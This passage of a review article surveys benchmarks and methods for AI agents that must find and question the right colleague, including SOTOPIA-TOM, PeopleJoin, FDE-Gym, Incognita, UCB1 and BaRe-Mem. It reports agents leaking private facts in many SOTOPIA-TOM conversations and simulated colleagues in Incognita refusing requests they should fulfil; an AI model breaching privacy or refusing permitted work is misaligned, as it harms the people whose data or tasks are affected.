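In 820 of the 864 runs, or 94.9 per cent, the final description mentioned every column. Zuin and colleagues call this "full-knowledge recall", but the agent knew the columns from the start. An agent that listed them without talking to anybody would presumably have passed. In the other 44 runs, the description left out nearly a quarter of the columns on average, so the agent sometimes lost information it had been given.

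A language model rated the agent's descriptions an average of 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original documentation but 2.7 for coherence. The agent's own scores averaged 7.4 out of 10, and fell to 6.7 when the scoring model could see the original. On the 10-point scale, a description earns 5 for covering nearly everything about the columns, and needs unwritten know-how, such as which variables are useful, to reach 8. The typical description therefore seems to have explained the columns fairly well but lacked much of the unwritten know-how that the study set out to capture.

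The agent often never spoke to patient zero, especially in large companies:

| Employees | People contacted, counting repeats | Runs that reached patient zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.7 | 48% |
| 75 | 26.7 | 28% |
| 200 | 36.1 | 14% |

Informal connections shortened the search. The agent contacted people an average of 36.3 times in companies without such connections and 15.4 times in the most connected companies, where facts had also spread more widely.

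Zuin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between reaching patient zero and the faithfulness of the description, and concluded that the agent's success doesn't depend on finding the specialist. But the agent kept searching until it was satisfied, so it was more likely to reach patient zero when the other employees couldn't tell it enough. The specialist may have made a large difference in those harder runs without producing an overall correlation. The result also depends on facts having already spread. Ruth and Tomas never told anyone else the discount limit, so the agent can't reconstruct it from what other people know.

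The simulated employees were unusually helpful too. Each received a description of what they knew, whom they knew and part of what those contacts knew, and readily shared this information, which partly made up for the lack of a central directory. Real colleagues may ignore a message, guess, avoid naming a friend to spare them another question, or name someone who has since changed jobs. The study didn't compare the agent with one that ignored referrals, so it doesn't show how much the referrals helped. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and report better documentation in preliminary results, but give no figures.

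### What the two methods cost

Suppose it takes r minutes to read a broadcast question and c minutes to deal with a personal one. Broadcasting to n people takes nr minutes of their time, and a search that contacts k people takes kc. Broadcasting is therefore cheaper when

n < kc / r

If reading a broadcast takes each person half a minute, a personal question takes three minutes, and a search by referral needs five people, broadcasting takes less total time in groups of fewer than 30. In a company of 400, a broadcast would take 200 minutes of people's time and referrals 15. But if a search in a company of 200 takes 36 contacts, as it did in the simulations by Zuin and colleagues, referrals take 108 minutes and a broadcast takes 100. The searching agent in those simulations was collecting up to 20 facts, so a broadcast would also have brought many replies to read. Programs take so little time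 to read a message that broadcasting among them can make sense in far larger groups.

Referrals are slower than a broadcast because the agent has to wait for each reply before it knows whom to ask next. If people take two hours to answer, five steps take ten hours, while a broadcast may bring an answer in two. Following several referrals at once saves time, but the number of people asked grows quickly. If everyone names two new people, six steps can reach 126 people. With a broadcast, the whole company learns what the agent is working on, which may be unacceptable when the question concerns a customer's discount.

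The agent can combine the two methods by writing to a small group and asking for either the answer or a name. If sales and finance have 20 people between them, a message to both departments would take about ten minutes of their time. It would reach Ruth and Tomas directly, and anyone who remembers that they met in March could point the agent to them.

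## Do current agents find the right party when nobody tells them who it is?

The tests described so far mostly isolate one step of the search. In HiL-Bench, for example, a single person knows everything the agent needs, so the agent never has to choose whom to ask. A few other tests combine the steps. Several parties each hold part of what the agent needs to finish a job, and it has to reach the right ones and get the information from them. These tests differ most in how much the researchers tell the agent at the start. The agent gets a map of each party's expertise in the easiest test and only six names in the hardest.

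### A map of the experts

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have such a map. A language model wrote its 160 workplace scenarios, and people checked them. Each involves three to five agents that hold different facts and need some of each other's. In one, a manager, a human resources (HR) agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The map lists HR as the expert on layoff policy and finance as the expert on savings. The manager's instructions give it only a broad aim, such as finding the earliest lawful date for the layoffs, so it has to work out which facts it needs before it can look up who has them.

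The agents also have to respect privacy. They may announce some facts to the whole group, may share others only in a private message, and must keep some to themselves, such as which employee is on protected leave. Each agent's aims hint at one or two of the others' secrets, which tempts it to ask for things it must not learn. The agent drafting the renewal quote has a milder version of this problem, because it should ask Ruth about the discount limit privately instead of writing to the whole company.

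The researchers measure asking by *inquiry alignment*, roughly the share of needed facts that an agent deliberately requests from the right expert through a suitable channel. An agent gets no credit for a fact that arrives unasked. Three other measures cover whether agents share what they should, how early they receive what they need, and how often they seriously breach privacy. The combined score is the geometric mean of the four, presumably with the breach rate subtracted from 1. As with the harmonic mean in Ask-F1, any one low part pulls it down. For example, three perfect scores and a fourth of 0.16 would give 0.16^(1/4), or about 0.63.

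The table compares a plain prompt with one of the researchers' improved versions, in which each agent keeps a record of what the others know and want.

| Model | Inquiry alignment, plain | Inquiry alignment, with record | Combined score, plain | Combined score, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
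| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 reached the best combined score, 0.62, with a different prompt. Its lowest score was 0.29 on inquiry alignment, compared with 0.78 on sharing and 0.99 on speed. A perfect inquiry alignment score would have raised its combined score to roughly 0.9.

In 79.8 per cent of the cases where agents failed to request a fact properly, they never asked anyone for it. They asked the wrong party in 10.3 per cent of these cases and used the wrong channel in 9.9 per cent. Inquiry alignment averaged about 0.21 across all models and prompts, so the agents must have asked for a little over a third of the facts they needed. They put roughly a fifth of those questions to the wrong party, even though the map named the right one.

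YS and colleagues take the missing questions as evidence that agents struggle to turn a broad goal into a specific question. That is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-5's near-perfect score for speed suggests that agents also had less need to ask. Each agent has a list of facts it should share, and the agents tended to announce them in the opening rounds. An agent has no reason to ask for something a colleague has just volunteered, yet under this measure not asking counts as a failure to inquire. Ruth and Tomas had no instruction to volunteer the discount limit, so not asking would hurt the renewal agent more.

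Agents that didn't get a fact early rarely tried to get it later. Conversations averaged about 18 rounds, but the agents did nearly all their learning in the first four.

### Thinking about what others know

*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The researchers tried two prompts that encourage it. In the first, a separate call to the same model writes a note from scratch before each turn, covering what every other agent knows, wants and thinks of the speaker, as well as any privacy risks. The second keeps the running record used in the table above, updates it as messages arrive, and lists the facts the agent still needs.

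Both prompts raised the combined score of all six models, and the running record worked better for every model except GPT-5. The fresh notes protected privacy better. At least one serious breach occurred in 30.9 per cent of conversations with the plain prompt and in 12.8 per cent with the notes. The agents didn't reduce breaches by saying less. With the notes, for example, GPT-4o shared more of what it should have, while its breach rate fell from 9.2 to 1.9 per cent.

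To test whether the running record helps only by giving the agent somewhere to keep track of things, the researchers gave GPT-4o a record of the same size and structure, with its own plans in place of the other agents' beliefs. Its combined score was 0.33 with its own plans and 0.40 with others' beliefs, so tracking those beliefs did help. But its inquiry alignment was higher with its own plans (0.33) than with others' beliefs (0.27). Knowing what other agents have already heard helps an agent decide what to tell them. Tracking what information is still missing may matter more for asking good questions, though this comparison covers only one old model.

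Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did badly partly because they sometimes broke the required message format or addressed messages to names that didn't match any participant. These errors can stop an agent from sending its question even when it has worked out which colleague to ask.

### Job titles in place of a map

Earlier tests identified agents' colleagues but did not measure how well the agents chose among them. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks and a chat system. Language models play the colleagues, each of whom has a name, role, responsibilities and projects. In one finance task, the agent must direct its questions to the correct finance director, David Wong. The best agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks. That figure covers coding, web browsing and paperwork as well as messages to colleagues, so it is a poor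 measure of whether agents approached the right people.

*Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task Under Information Asymmetry* (2024) describes *iAgents*, a design for assistants that can usually read only their own user's information. The design copies the users' social network, so each person's agent exchanges information with the agents of people that person knows. The network narrows down whom to ask, much as acquaintances did in the message-chain experiments.

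EntCollabBench, a test introduced in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), requires agents to work out whose job something is. It has 11 agents in six departments, and each agent has tools only for its own role. One agent receives a request describing a business goal and must do its part and hand the rest to others. Every task involves at least two departments. The handover tools include role names, such as HR service specialist, so an agent knows which colleagues exist and roughly what they do.

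In the results from May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 62.0 per cent of the 300 tasks, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 57.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 52.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 47.7. GPT-5.4 completed 42.3 per cent. Strong models often did more than 80 per cent of the work in individual roles correctly. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is routing work between agents, passing on context and coordinating. But some of the gap between performance on individual roles and on whole tasks would appear even if handovers were perfect. If three agents each do their part correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

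The records of failed runs are more informative. Agents often left out a handover that the task required, or made it before the necessary work was ready. They also handed over work without the material their colleague needed, so the agent in charge of the knowledge base might be asked to publish an article without receiving its text. That agent did considerably better on tasks that began with it than on tasks that reached it through other agents. These are mostly failures to involve a colleague or to brief one properly, and an agent can make them without confusing one role with another.

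### Vague and misleading profiles

Real staff profiles are usually less reliable than a map or a job title. Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025), in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, reproduced this problem in a test called PeopleJoin. They took databases that other researchers had built to test question answering and turned each into an organisation of 2 to 20 people. Each person holds one document, usually a whole table from the database, and a language model answers for them. One person asks the agent a question. The agent can read that person's document but has to message the others about theirs.

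The researchers then made the search harder in three ways:

- They split one table in each organisation, so that two people hold half the rows each. This affects 25 per cent of the 500 test questions.
- They gave some people a profile that credits them with a document someone else holds. The person named in the profile knows who really has it and can refer the agent there. This affects 22 per cent of the questions.
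- They removed a table, so that nobody can answer 9 per cent of the questions.

The agent finds people by searching short descriptions of them, such as a note that Chen probably knows about teachers' salaries. A language model wrote these descriptions from the names of the tables and columns, and they are often vague. For instance, a description may mention student demographics without specifying which details the person has.

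A language model scored each final answer 0, 50 or 100. The researchers compared their best agent with one that sent everyone the user's question once and one that asked nobody. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo.

| Agent | Average score | Messages | Precision of people contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses whom to ask | 54.8 | 9.0 | 0.61 |
| Messages everyone once | 34.6 | 11.4 | 0.37 |
| Asks nobody | 19.2 | 4.1 | – |
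| Perfect agent | 100 | 7.0 | 1.00 |

The agent that chose whom to ask found most of the knowledge holders (recall of 0.89), but it also interrupted a fair number of people who couldn't help.

The agent that messaged everyone reached every holder but produced worse answers because it could only repeat the user's question, and often nobody can answer the question as the user put it. Suppose the user asks which department's head earns the most. One colleague has a list of department heads and another has the salaries, so each may truthfully reply that they don't know. An agent has to ask the first for the names and the second for the pay. The 20-point gap therefore reflects better questions and follow-up as well as a better choice of people.

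An agent that asks nobody scores 19 points, but up to nine of those could come from the questions that have no answer, since it would get all of them right by reporting that it can't find the answer.

Questions that required a referral were the hardest. The best agent averaged 38.0 on them and 50.0 on questions about a split table. It scored 87.5 on the unanswerable questions, so it could usually tell when the organisation lacked the information. On this evidence, a wrong directory entry causes more harm than a missing one, even when the person named can correct the mistake.

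Jhamtani and colleagues examined 40 of the best agent's imperfect answers. In 30 per cent of them, the agent failed to contact everyone it needed and gave a wrong answer. In another 20 per cent, it missed someone but admitted that it didn't have all the information. In 25 per cent, it reached people but worded its question badly or too narrowly, and they concluded that they had nothing relevant. In another 10 per cent, it failed to use the tools properly, for example by never searching for people. So half of the failures involved a holder the agent never reached. Its average recall was high, but missing one of two holders is enough to spoil an answer.

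Writing notes to itself before acting helped the agent find the right people. Without the notes, its recall fell from 0.89 to 0.82 and its score from 54.8 to 48.0. The choice of model mattered more. Phi-3 Medium, a much smaller model, reached only about half the people it needed and scored 24.4.

In a second set of tasks, the agent had to write a summary from news articles scattered among colleagues, whose profiles were keywords taken from the articles. These accurate profiles almost eliminated wasted messages, and the same agent's precision rose to 0.99, with a recall of 0.88. But the profiles didn't show how much relevant information each person had. In 38 per cent of the weak summaries the researchers examined, the agent didn't ask a follow-up question when one person had several relevant articles. In another 38 per cent, it lost track of its goal or ended the conversation too soon, for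 example after a colleague's passing remark.

These results depend on language models that play the colleagues. To check them, the researchers had people take over one role in 100 of the database questions, always that of a colleague the agent needed. The agent's average score was 50 with these participants and 44 when models played every colleague. The participants wrote slightly longer replies than the models and asked for clarification more often. The difference in scores is small for 100 questions, but it's reassuring that the agent didn't do worse with real people. However, the participants had been asked to behave as respectful colleagues, already had the relevant document, and weren't busy with other work, which is when real colleagues are hardest to reach.

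GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the stronger models in the test, are several generations old. No PeopleJoin results for newer models appear to have been published, so the 54.8 figure reflects how agents did in early 2025.

### A staff list and an uninformed client

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Its agents play engineers whom a supplier sends to improve a customer's systems. Each agent has a staff directory, a copy of the system, past data, and documents that may be out of date. It has to work out from these what people do and who might know the rules that matter. Nobody warns it that some staff are irrelevant, that others should not be contacted, or that the manager who requested the work may have asked for the wrong thing.

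In one of the 20 scenarios, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary e-mail and a chatbot, but the company is losing money because a program wrongly blames a contractor for some of its downtime, and the contractor disputes the claims. To fix this, the agent must find the rule in the contract, confirm its meaning with a cost engineer and get approval from someone who is away that week. Other versions of each scenario change the facts, including who holds the crucial information, so an agent can't rely on having seen a similar case. The 95 tasks include more than 130 simulated staff members. The researchers fixed in advance what each staff member knows, gets wrong and will disclose, and a small language model only matches the agent's questions to topics.

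The three leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, asked 10 to 12 questions per task and obtained 72 to 85 per cent of the key facts that staff could give them. An agent gets a fact from staff only if it contacts someone who holds it and asks about the right topic, so these models must have reached the right people most of the time. Mistral Small 4 asked 0.7 questions per task and obtained 6 per cent of the facts.

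Each agent's score is the improvement it brings to the customer's business, as a share of what an expert's solution achieves, minus a penalty for the staff time it uses. Every person has a hidden penalty per message, which rises if the agent tries that person's patience or breaks a rule about whom to contact.

| Model | Improvement | Cost of contact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
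| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

GPT-6 Astra's systems achieved at least 80 per cent of the expert's improvement on 36 of the 95 tasks, but on only 9 after penalties for contacting people were subtracted. It seems harsh to penalise agents for something nobody told them about, although the directory and documents contain clues, and any newcomer to a company should assume that people's time is worth something. The penalties are also the scenario writers' estimates. The share of facts obtained is therefore better evidence of how well agents find knowledge, while the penalties give a rough idea of how much they bother people.

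To measure the effect of the search itself, the researchers also gave the agents 20 of the tasks with all the relevant rules in the instructions. The three leading models then scored between 0.73 and 0.82. When they had to discover the rules but still had a correct description of the problem, they asked about twice as many questions or more and scored between 0.39 and 0.62. Replacing that description with the manager's original request, which could be misguided, lowered their average score by only another 0.04. Yang and colleagues had expected the misguided request to be the main obstacle. They suggest that an agent that asks staff about the rules also finds out what the customer really needs.

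The test's results don't include how often an agent approached somebody who couldn't help, so they have no equivalent of PeopleJoin's precision. The researchers are still collecting results from human experts on the same tasks. Until those are available, it's hard to know whether 85 per cent of the key facts is a good result.

### Six names and nothing else

The agents in Incognita, the test by Hsu and Lu, start with the least information. It uses 18 customer-service tasks for an online shop, such as exchanging an item or cancelling an order, and runs each in three settings:

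- *direct*: the agent has all the tools and talks only to the customer;
- *one intermediary*: the agent has no tools, but a colleague called Vega has all of them and can look up or change anything;
- *distributed*: six colleagues called Aster, Boreal, Cygnus, Dorian, Elara and Fenn share out Vega's tools and knowledge, and the agent doesn't know who has what.

The colleagues' names give no clue to what they do. Before Boreal can exchange a lamp, the agent may have to get the customer's internal number from Elara, a list of orders from Aster, the contents of an order from Dorian and the available alternatives from Cygnus. Each colleague sees only the messages the agent sends to that colleague. If the agent asks the wrong colleague, that colleague refuses and doesn't suggest whom to try next.

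Success averaged 0.83 in the direct setting, 0.74 with one intermediary and 0.45 in the distributed setting, but models differed widely. The last column of the table shows how much each model's success fell when six colleagues replaced Vega, with a 95 per cent interval.

| Model | Direct | One intermediary | Distributed | Loss at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.17 |
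| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.30 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.11 ± 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

The two older models clearly did worse when they had to find out who could help. The intervals for the two newer ones include both zero and a loss of 0.3, so it's unclear whether they did worse.

None of the differences between the four models is statistically clear in the other two settings, but five of the six pairs differ clearly in the distributed setting. Hsu and Lu noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and their additional test confirmed it only for the comparisons with GPT-5.2. Still, GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate of the four when it held all the tools and by far the lowest when it had to find them through others. A company that chose its agent based on ordinary tests could easily have picked the worst one for this kind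 of work.

### Reaching a colleague and getting an answer

An agent in the distributed setting could begin by asking all six colleagues what they do. The colleagues are instructed to answer a broad question with one sentence about their work, so six messages would produce a rough directory. That is few compared with the 26 actions in an average run. Yet agents sent 5.4 to 7.3 questions per run to colleagues who couldn't answer them, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 when Vega was the only colleague.

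The agents eventually found many of the right people, and every model contacted at least 62 per cent of the colleagues it needed. But GPT-5.2 got only 27 per cent of the colleagues it needed to take the step the task required, so it contacted at least a third of them without getting that step done. The share who took the required step rose to 53 per cent for GPT-5.4, 68 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 75 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

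The failed runs show the same pattern. Each setting had 216 runs.

| Where the run stopped | Direct | One intermediary | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never attempted the final action | 10 | 27 | 94 |
| It attempted the action and got it wrong | 23 | 25 | 19 |
| It did everything required, but the task still failed | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All failures | 36 | 56 | 118 |

Of the 94 distributed runs without a final attempt, 72 stalled after the agent had approached a holder, 12 before it approached one, and 10 when it already had all the facts. Newer models failed to obtain facts much less often. GPT-5.2 failed this way in 37 of its 54 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 10, while the number of failures to carry out the action stayed between 4 and 6. The newer models therefore did better because they were better at getting information from colleagues.

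Several features of the test could explain why contacting a colleague so often didn't help. Colleagues answer only what the agent asks, and they give brief summaries unless it asks for details. Those who make changes want the agent to confirm them first. Colleagues also need the right inputs. For example, Dorian can't look up an order without its number, so one missing fact can block everything that depends on it. An agent that writes to the right person before it has those inputs gets nothing, and may wrongly conclude that this person can't help.

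The colleagues' mistakes may also have caused some of the 72 failures. GPT-5.5 plays all six colleagues, and it can misread a clear request or refuse one it should carry out. FDE-Gym avoids part of this problem by fixing in advance what each person will disclose.

The distributed setting also has more colleagues than the setting with only Vega. They have narrower jobs and refuse requests outside them, and there are more language models that can make mistakes. The loss of 0.63 for GPT-5.2 therefore combines the effects of these changes with the effect of not knowing who holds what.

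The ban on referrals is particularly unrealistic. In most companies, someone who can't help will suggest a name, as the simulated employees did in the study by Zuin and colleagues. The colleagues in Incognita never do, so an agent that asks the wrong person has to guess again. The ban probably makes the search harder than it would be at work, although PeopleJoin's agents also struggled when they received referrals.

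The sample is small too. Hsu and Lu ran each of the 18 tasks three times per model, and all four models came from OpenAI. The tasks don't represent ordinary customer service, because they were chosen to spread the number of colleagues needed evenly from one to six. After the first batch of runs, Hsu and Lu found that eight task descriptions misrepresented what the customer knew or wanted, so they corrected them and repeated the affected runs.

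They propose a further setting that would settle much of this, in which agents have the same six colleagues, with the same narrow jobs and the same refusals, but also get a list of who does what. If agents did nearly as well with the list as they do with Vega, their main difficulty would be finding out who to ask. If they still did badly, their main difficulty would be dealing with six separate colleagues, and a better directory wouldn't help much.

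## Can an agent learn from experience whom to rely on?

The agents in PeopleJoin and Incognita started every task with no record of earlier exchanges. An agent that stays in one job can keep a record of whom it asked and how the answers turned out, then use it to choose whom to ask next. But an agent that asks for a fact usually can't tell whether the answer is right, because if it could, it would seldom need to ask.

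### The novice and the two experts

Suppose Ruth tells the renewal agent that the discount limit is 12 per cent, and the account manager tells it 15. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) analysed this predicament in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* A novice hears two experts disagree, knows too little to judge their claims directly, and must decide which of them to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use:

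- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- whether other experts agree;
- what third parties think of the two experts, including their credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A software agent can get some of each kind of evidence. It can ask both colleagues for their reasons, but Ruth can only say "we agreed it in March", and on harder questions the better debater may not be the better expert. It can poll the other six colleagues, but Goldman warns that more people agreeing adds little when they follow one another. If all six would repeat the account manager's figure whether or not it was true, their agreement is no evidence for it. Job titles and agent cards serve as credentials. The agent may also know that the account manager earns commission on renewals, which is a reason for the manager to favour a generous limit.

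Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and easy to check at another. This is his reply to the objection that someone who can't judge an expert's answer today couldn't have judged last month's answers either. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse years ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether it happens. The renewal agent can't judge "15 per cent" when it hears it, but it can learn a week later that finance has rejected the quote.

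### Each question is also a test

Once the agent starts getting such results, choosing whom to ask becomes a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, and with each pull he wins or loses money and learns something about that machine. Similarly, each time the agent asks a question, it gets an answer and learns something about the answerer. The agent can *exploit* what it knows by asking whoever has the best record, or *explore* by asking someone it has tested less.

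An agent that only exploits what it has learned can settle on the worse colleague. Suppose colleague A is right 60 per cent of the time and colleague B 50 per cent. The agent asks each of them once, and from then on asks whoever has the higher average. With a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A's first answer is wrong and B's is right. A's average is then zero, and B's can't fall to zero because it includes one right answer, so the agent never asks A again.

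UCB1, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, prevents this by adding a bonus for people the agent has seldom asked. The agent asks everyone once, then always chooses the person i with the highest value of

m_i + c · √(ln t / n_i)

Here m_i is the share of i's answers that were right, n_i is the number of times the agent has asked i, t is the number of questions it has asked in total, and c sets how much it explores. The sum is an optimistic estimate of how good i might be. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".)

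Suppose c is 1 and the agent has asked ten questions. Tomas answered eight and got six right, and the analyst answered two and got one right.

- Tomas: 0.75 + √(2.30 / 8) = 1.29
- Analyst: 0.50 + √(2.30 / 2) = 1.57

The agent asks the analyst, despite the worse record, because two answers are so little evidence of how good the analyst is. If the analyst gets this one wrong, the analyst's score falls to 1.23 and Tomas's rises slightly to 1.30, so the agent goes back to Tomas. If the analyst gets it right, the analyst's score stays at 1.56 and the agent asks the analyst again. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus of a colleague the agent hasn't been asking also grows, but more and more slowly. The agent therefore returns to everybody eventually, but to poor answerers less and less often.

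### Models left to choose for themselves

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Choi, Li and colleagues tested whether language models strike this balance without help. An agent had to pass each of 50 simple sums in turn to one of two simulated peers. Peer A was right 60 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the agent had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, and included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. They ran the test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, all of which were old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026.

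UCB1 favoured A but kept trying B. The language models tended to give nearly all 50 sums to one peer, and in many runs that peer was B. This mattered little here, since always asking B would give only five fewer right answers in 50 on average. But when A was the worse peer and was right just 10 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-7B still often sent it almost every sum. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, though still much less than UCB1.

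Qwen2.5-7B then received some help in runs where one peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. A run counted as stuck if the agent chose the worse peer for most of the last ten questions.

| How the agent chose | Runs stuck on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Model reads the record | 50.0% |
| Model also reads the UCB1 formula | 23.3% |
| Model reads UCB1 scores from a calculator | 0% |
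| UCB1 chooses, without the model | 0% |

On its own, the model did no better than if it had chosen at random at the start and kept to that choice. It could act on the scores but couldn't reliably calculate them. The harness around a model can do the arithmetic, so this is easy to fix.

Choi and colleagues also propose a broader remedy, MACE, in which the language model no longer chooses which peer to consult. MACE predicts how useful each peer will be from features such as its past results and how much its last answer differs from the agent's, then adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does. In one test, GPT-5 and three small models answered graduate-level science questions, and each could consult one peer per round for three rounds. When the models chose their own peers, GPT-5 picked Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds.

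| Who chose the peer | Accuracy while learning | Accuracy afterwards, on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| The models | 43% | 46% |
| Chance | 47% | 44% |
| MACE | 54% | 58% |

MACE has advantages that an agent in real use would lack. It was given the correct answer to learn from after every round, and its features summarise what every peer had just answered, so it had in effect already consulted all of them. It also helped less when the peers were more alike. In a group of GPT-5, GPT-4 and two small versions of GPT-5.4, MACE beat the models' own choices by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

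### When to ignore the advisors

UCB1 keeps a single average for each colleague, but Tomas may be reliable on payment terms and unreliable on discounts. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a "Bayesian reliability memory" that estimates how reliable each advisor is on the kind of question at hand. Several advisors offer answers to a central model, which has to answer the question. The memory gives each answer a score with two main parts. One depends on who gave the answer and how the central model internally represents the question, and the other depends on the answer itself.

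When the correct answer becomes known, the memory counts a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and moves its score part of the way towards the result. With one advisor and one kind of question, the update reduces to

new score = old score + [v / (1 + v)] · (result − old score)

where v is the memory's remaining uncertainty about the score. If v starts at 1, the fraction in brackets is 1/2 for the first result, then 1/3, then 1/4. Two right answers raise the score from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.67, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.25. The memory converts these scores into probabilities that the advisor is right, which go from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.72 and 0.59.

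The memory also estimates how often the central model is right on its own, and uses this to decide whether to consult anyone. Let κ be the model's chance of being right alone, T the reliability of the best advisor, ρ the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. Its expected accuracy with advice is

Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

and it consults if that is at least κ. For example, if κ is 0.7, ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.2, the model should consult when T is at least 0.5. If κ rises to 0.8, T has to reach 0.67. When the model does consult, the software makes it pay less attention to the less reliable advisors' answers. This means changing the model's internal calculations, so it works only with models whose internals are accessible.

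In tests from September 2026, the researchers replaced a growing share of the answers from six small advisors with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of one central model, Qwen3-14B, on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests.

| Method | No answers replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Majority vote of the advisors | 64.1% | 24.5% | 1.2% |
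| Reads all the advice, no memory | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Always consults, with memory | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |

It helped to know which advisor to trust most as long as some advice was good, but when nearly all of it was bad, the model also needed the option of ignoring everyone. BaRe-Mem consulted advisors on 90 per cent of questions in the first column and 21 per cent in the last. The other five central models showed the same pattern. The majority vote results show how badly Goldman's second kind of evidence can fail when advisors are wrong at the same time.

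In these tests, all the advisors had answered before the memory was used, so it helped the model decide whom to believe, not whom to ask. In a separate experiment on whom to ask, a lead agent worked through 2,417 multi-step questions by giving each step to one worker, and tried the next worker on its list if it rejected the report. With a perfect check on every report, teams that used BaRe-Mem's ranking completed 52 to 55 per cent of the questions, depending on the lead model. That was 2 to 5 points more than with a simple count of each worker's past successes, and 9 to 11 points more than when the lead agent chose for itself. A simple count would probably achieve much of this gain, and is far easier to build.

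The lead agents were poor judges of the reports they received. When they did the checking themselves, completion was 12 to 14 points lower than with the perfect check. One of them, Ministral-8B, did slightly worse by checking than by accepting every first report. The memory learned from the correct answers no matter who did the checking, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would learn from an agent's own faulty verdicts.

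### Profiles of colleagues

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, base part of their system, LLMA-Mem, directly on the theory of transactive memory in human groups. It stores records of past tasks, procedures distilled from those records, and a "transactive" part with two kinds of entry:

- *agent profiles*, which list each agent's specialities, its proficiency at each type of task, whom it has worked with and its overall success rate;
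- *team patterns*, which record the types of task that a particular combination of agents handles well.

The system consults these entries when it divides up work and forms teams.

The researchers, who published in April 2026, gave teams 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. The teams ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 or one of two Qwen3 models. The researchers scored them out of 100 by averaging task quality and teamwork over the whole sequence. Compared with having no memory, LLMA-Mem raised the score by 0.3 to 5.9 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and field, and lowered it by 0.6 points in the other.

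It's unclear whether the profiles contributed to these gains, because no experiment removes only the profiles. The experiments vary only the size of the team, which agents can read which memories, and how often the system distils new procedures. The prompts printed in the paper have sections for past experiences and procedures but none for the profiles, although the descriptions of other agents might include them. The success rates may also be uninformative about skill, because all agents will have the same rate if they all take part in every task and share its outcome.

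An agent should look at a stored procedure's record of successes and failures as well as its text. For example, one procedure recommends a "proven sequential workflow" that had succeeded 24 times and failed 22 times.

### Storing the knowledge instead

An agent doesn't have to learn whom to ask if it can look up what others have already worked out. Researchers now also use the term "transactive memory" for such shared records, though it originally included knowing who knows what. For instance, *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a running summary that a team of agents shares.

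Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a much larger store from the successful runs of more than 30 models, cutting each run into short pieces. To find a piece, the software compares the agent's task and latest steps with the situation in which the piece begins. The agent then sees what the earlier agent did next. A second program can reorder the results using features such as the earlier agent's scores on public tests.

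The researchers tested the store in June 2026 on 274 simulated household tasks and 88 tasks on websites. It contained no solutions to the test tasks but did include similar ones.

| | Household tasks completed | Website tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 47% | 18% |
| Store | 55% | 20% |
| Store, with best reordering | 64% | 20% |

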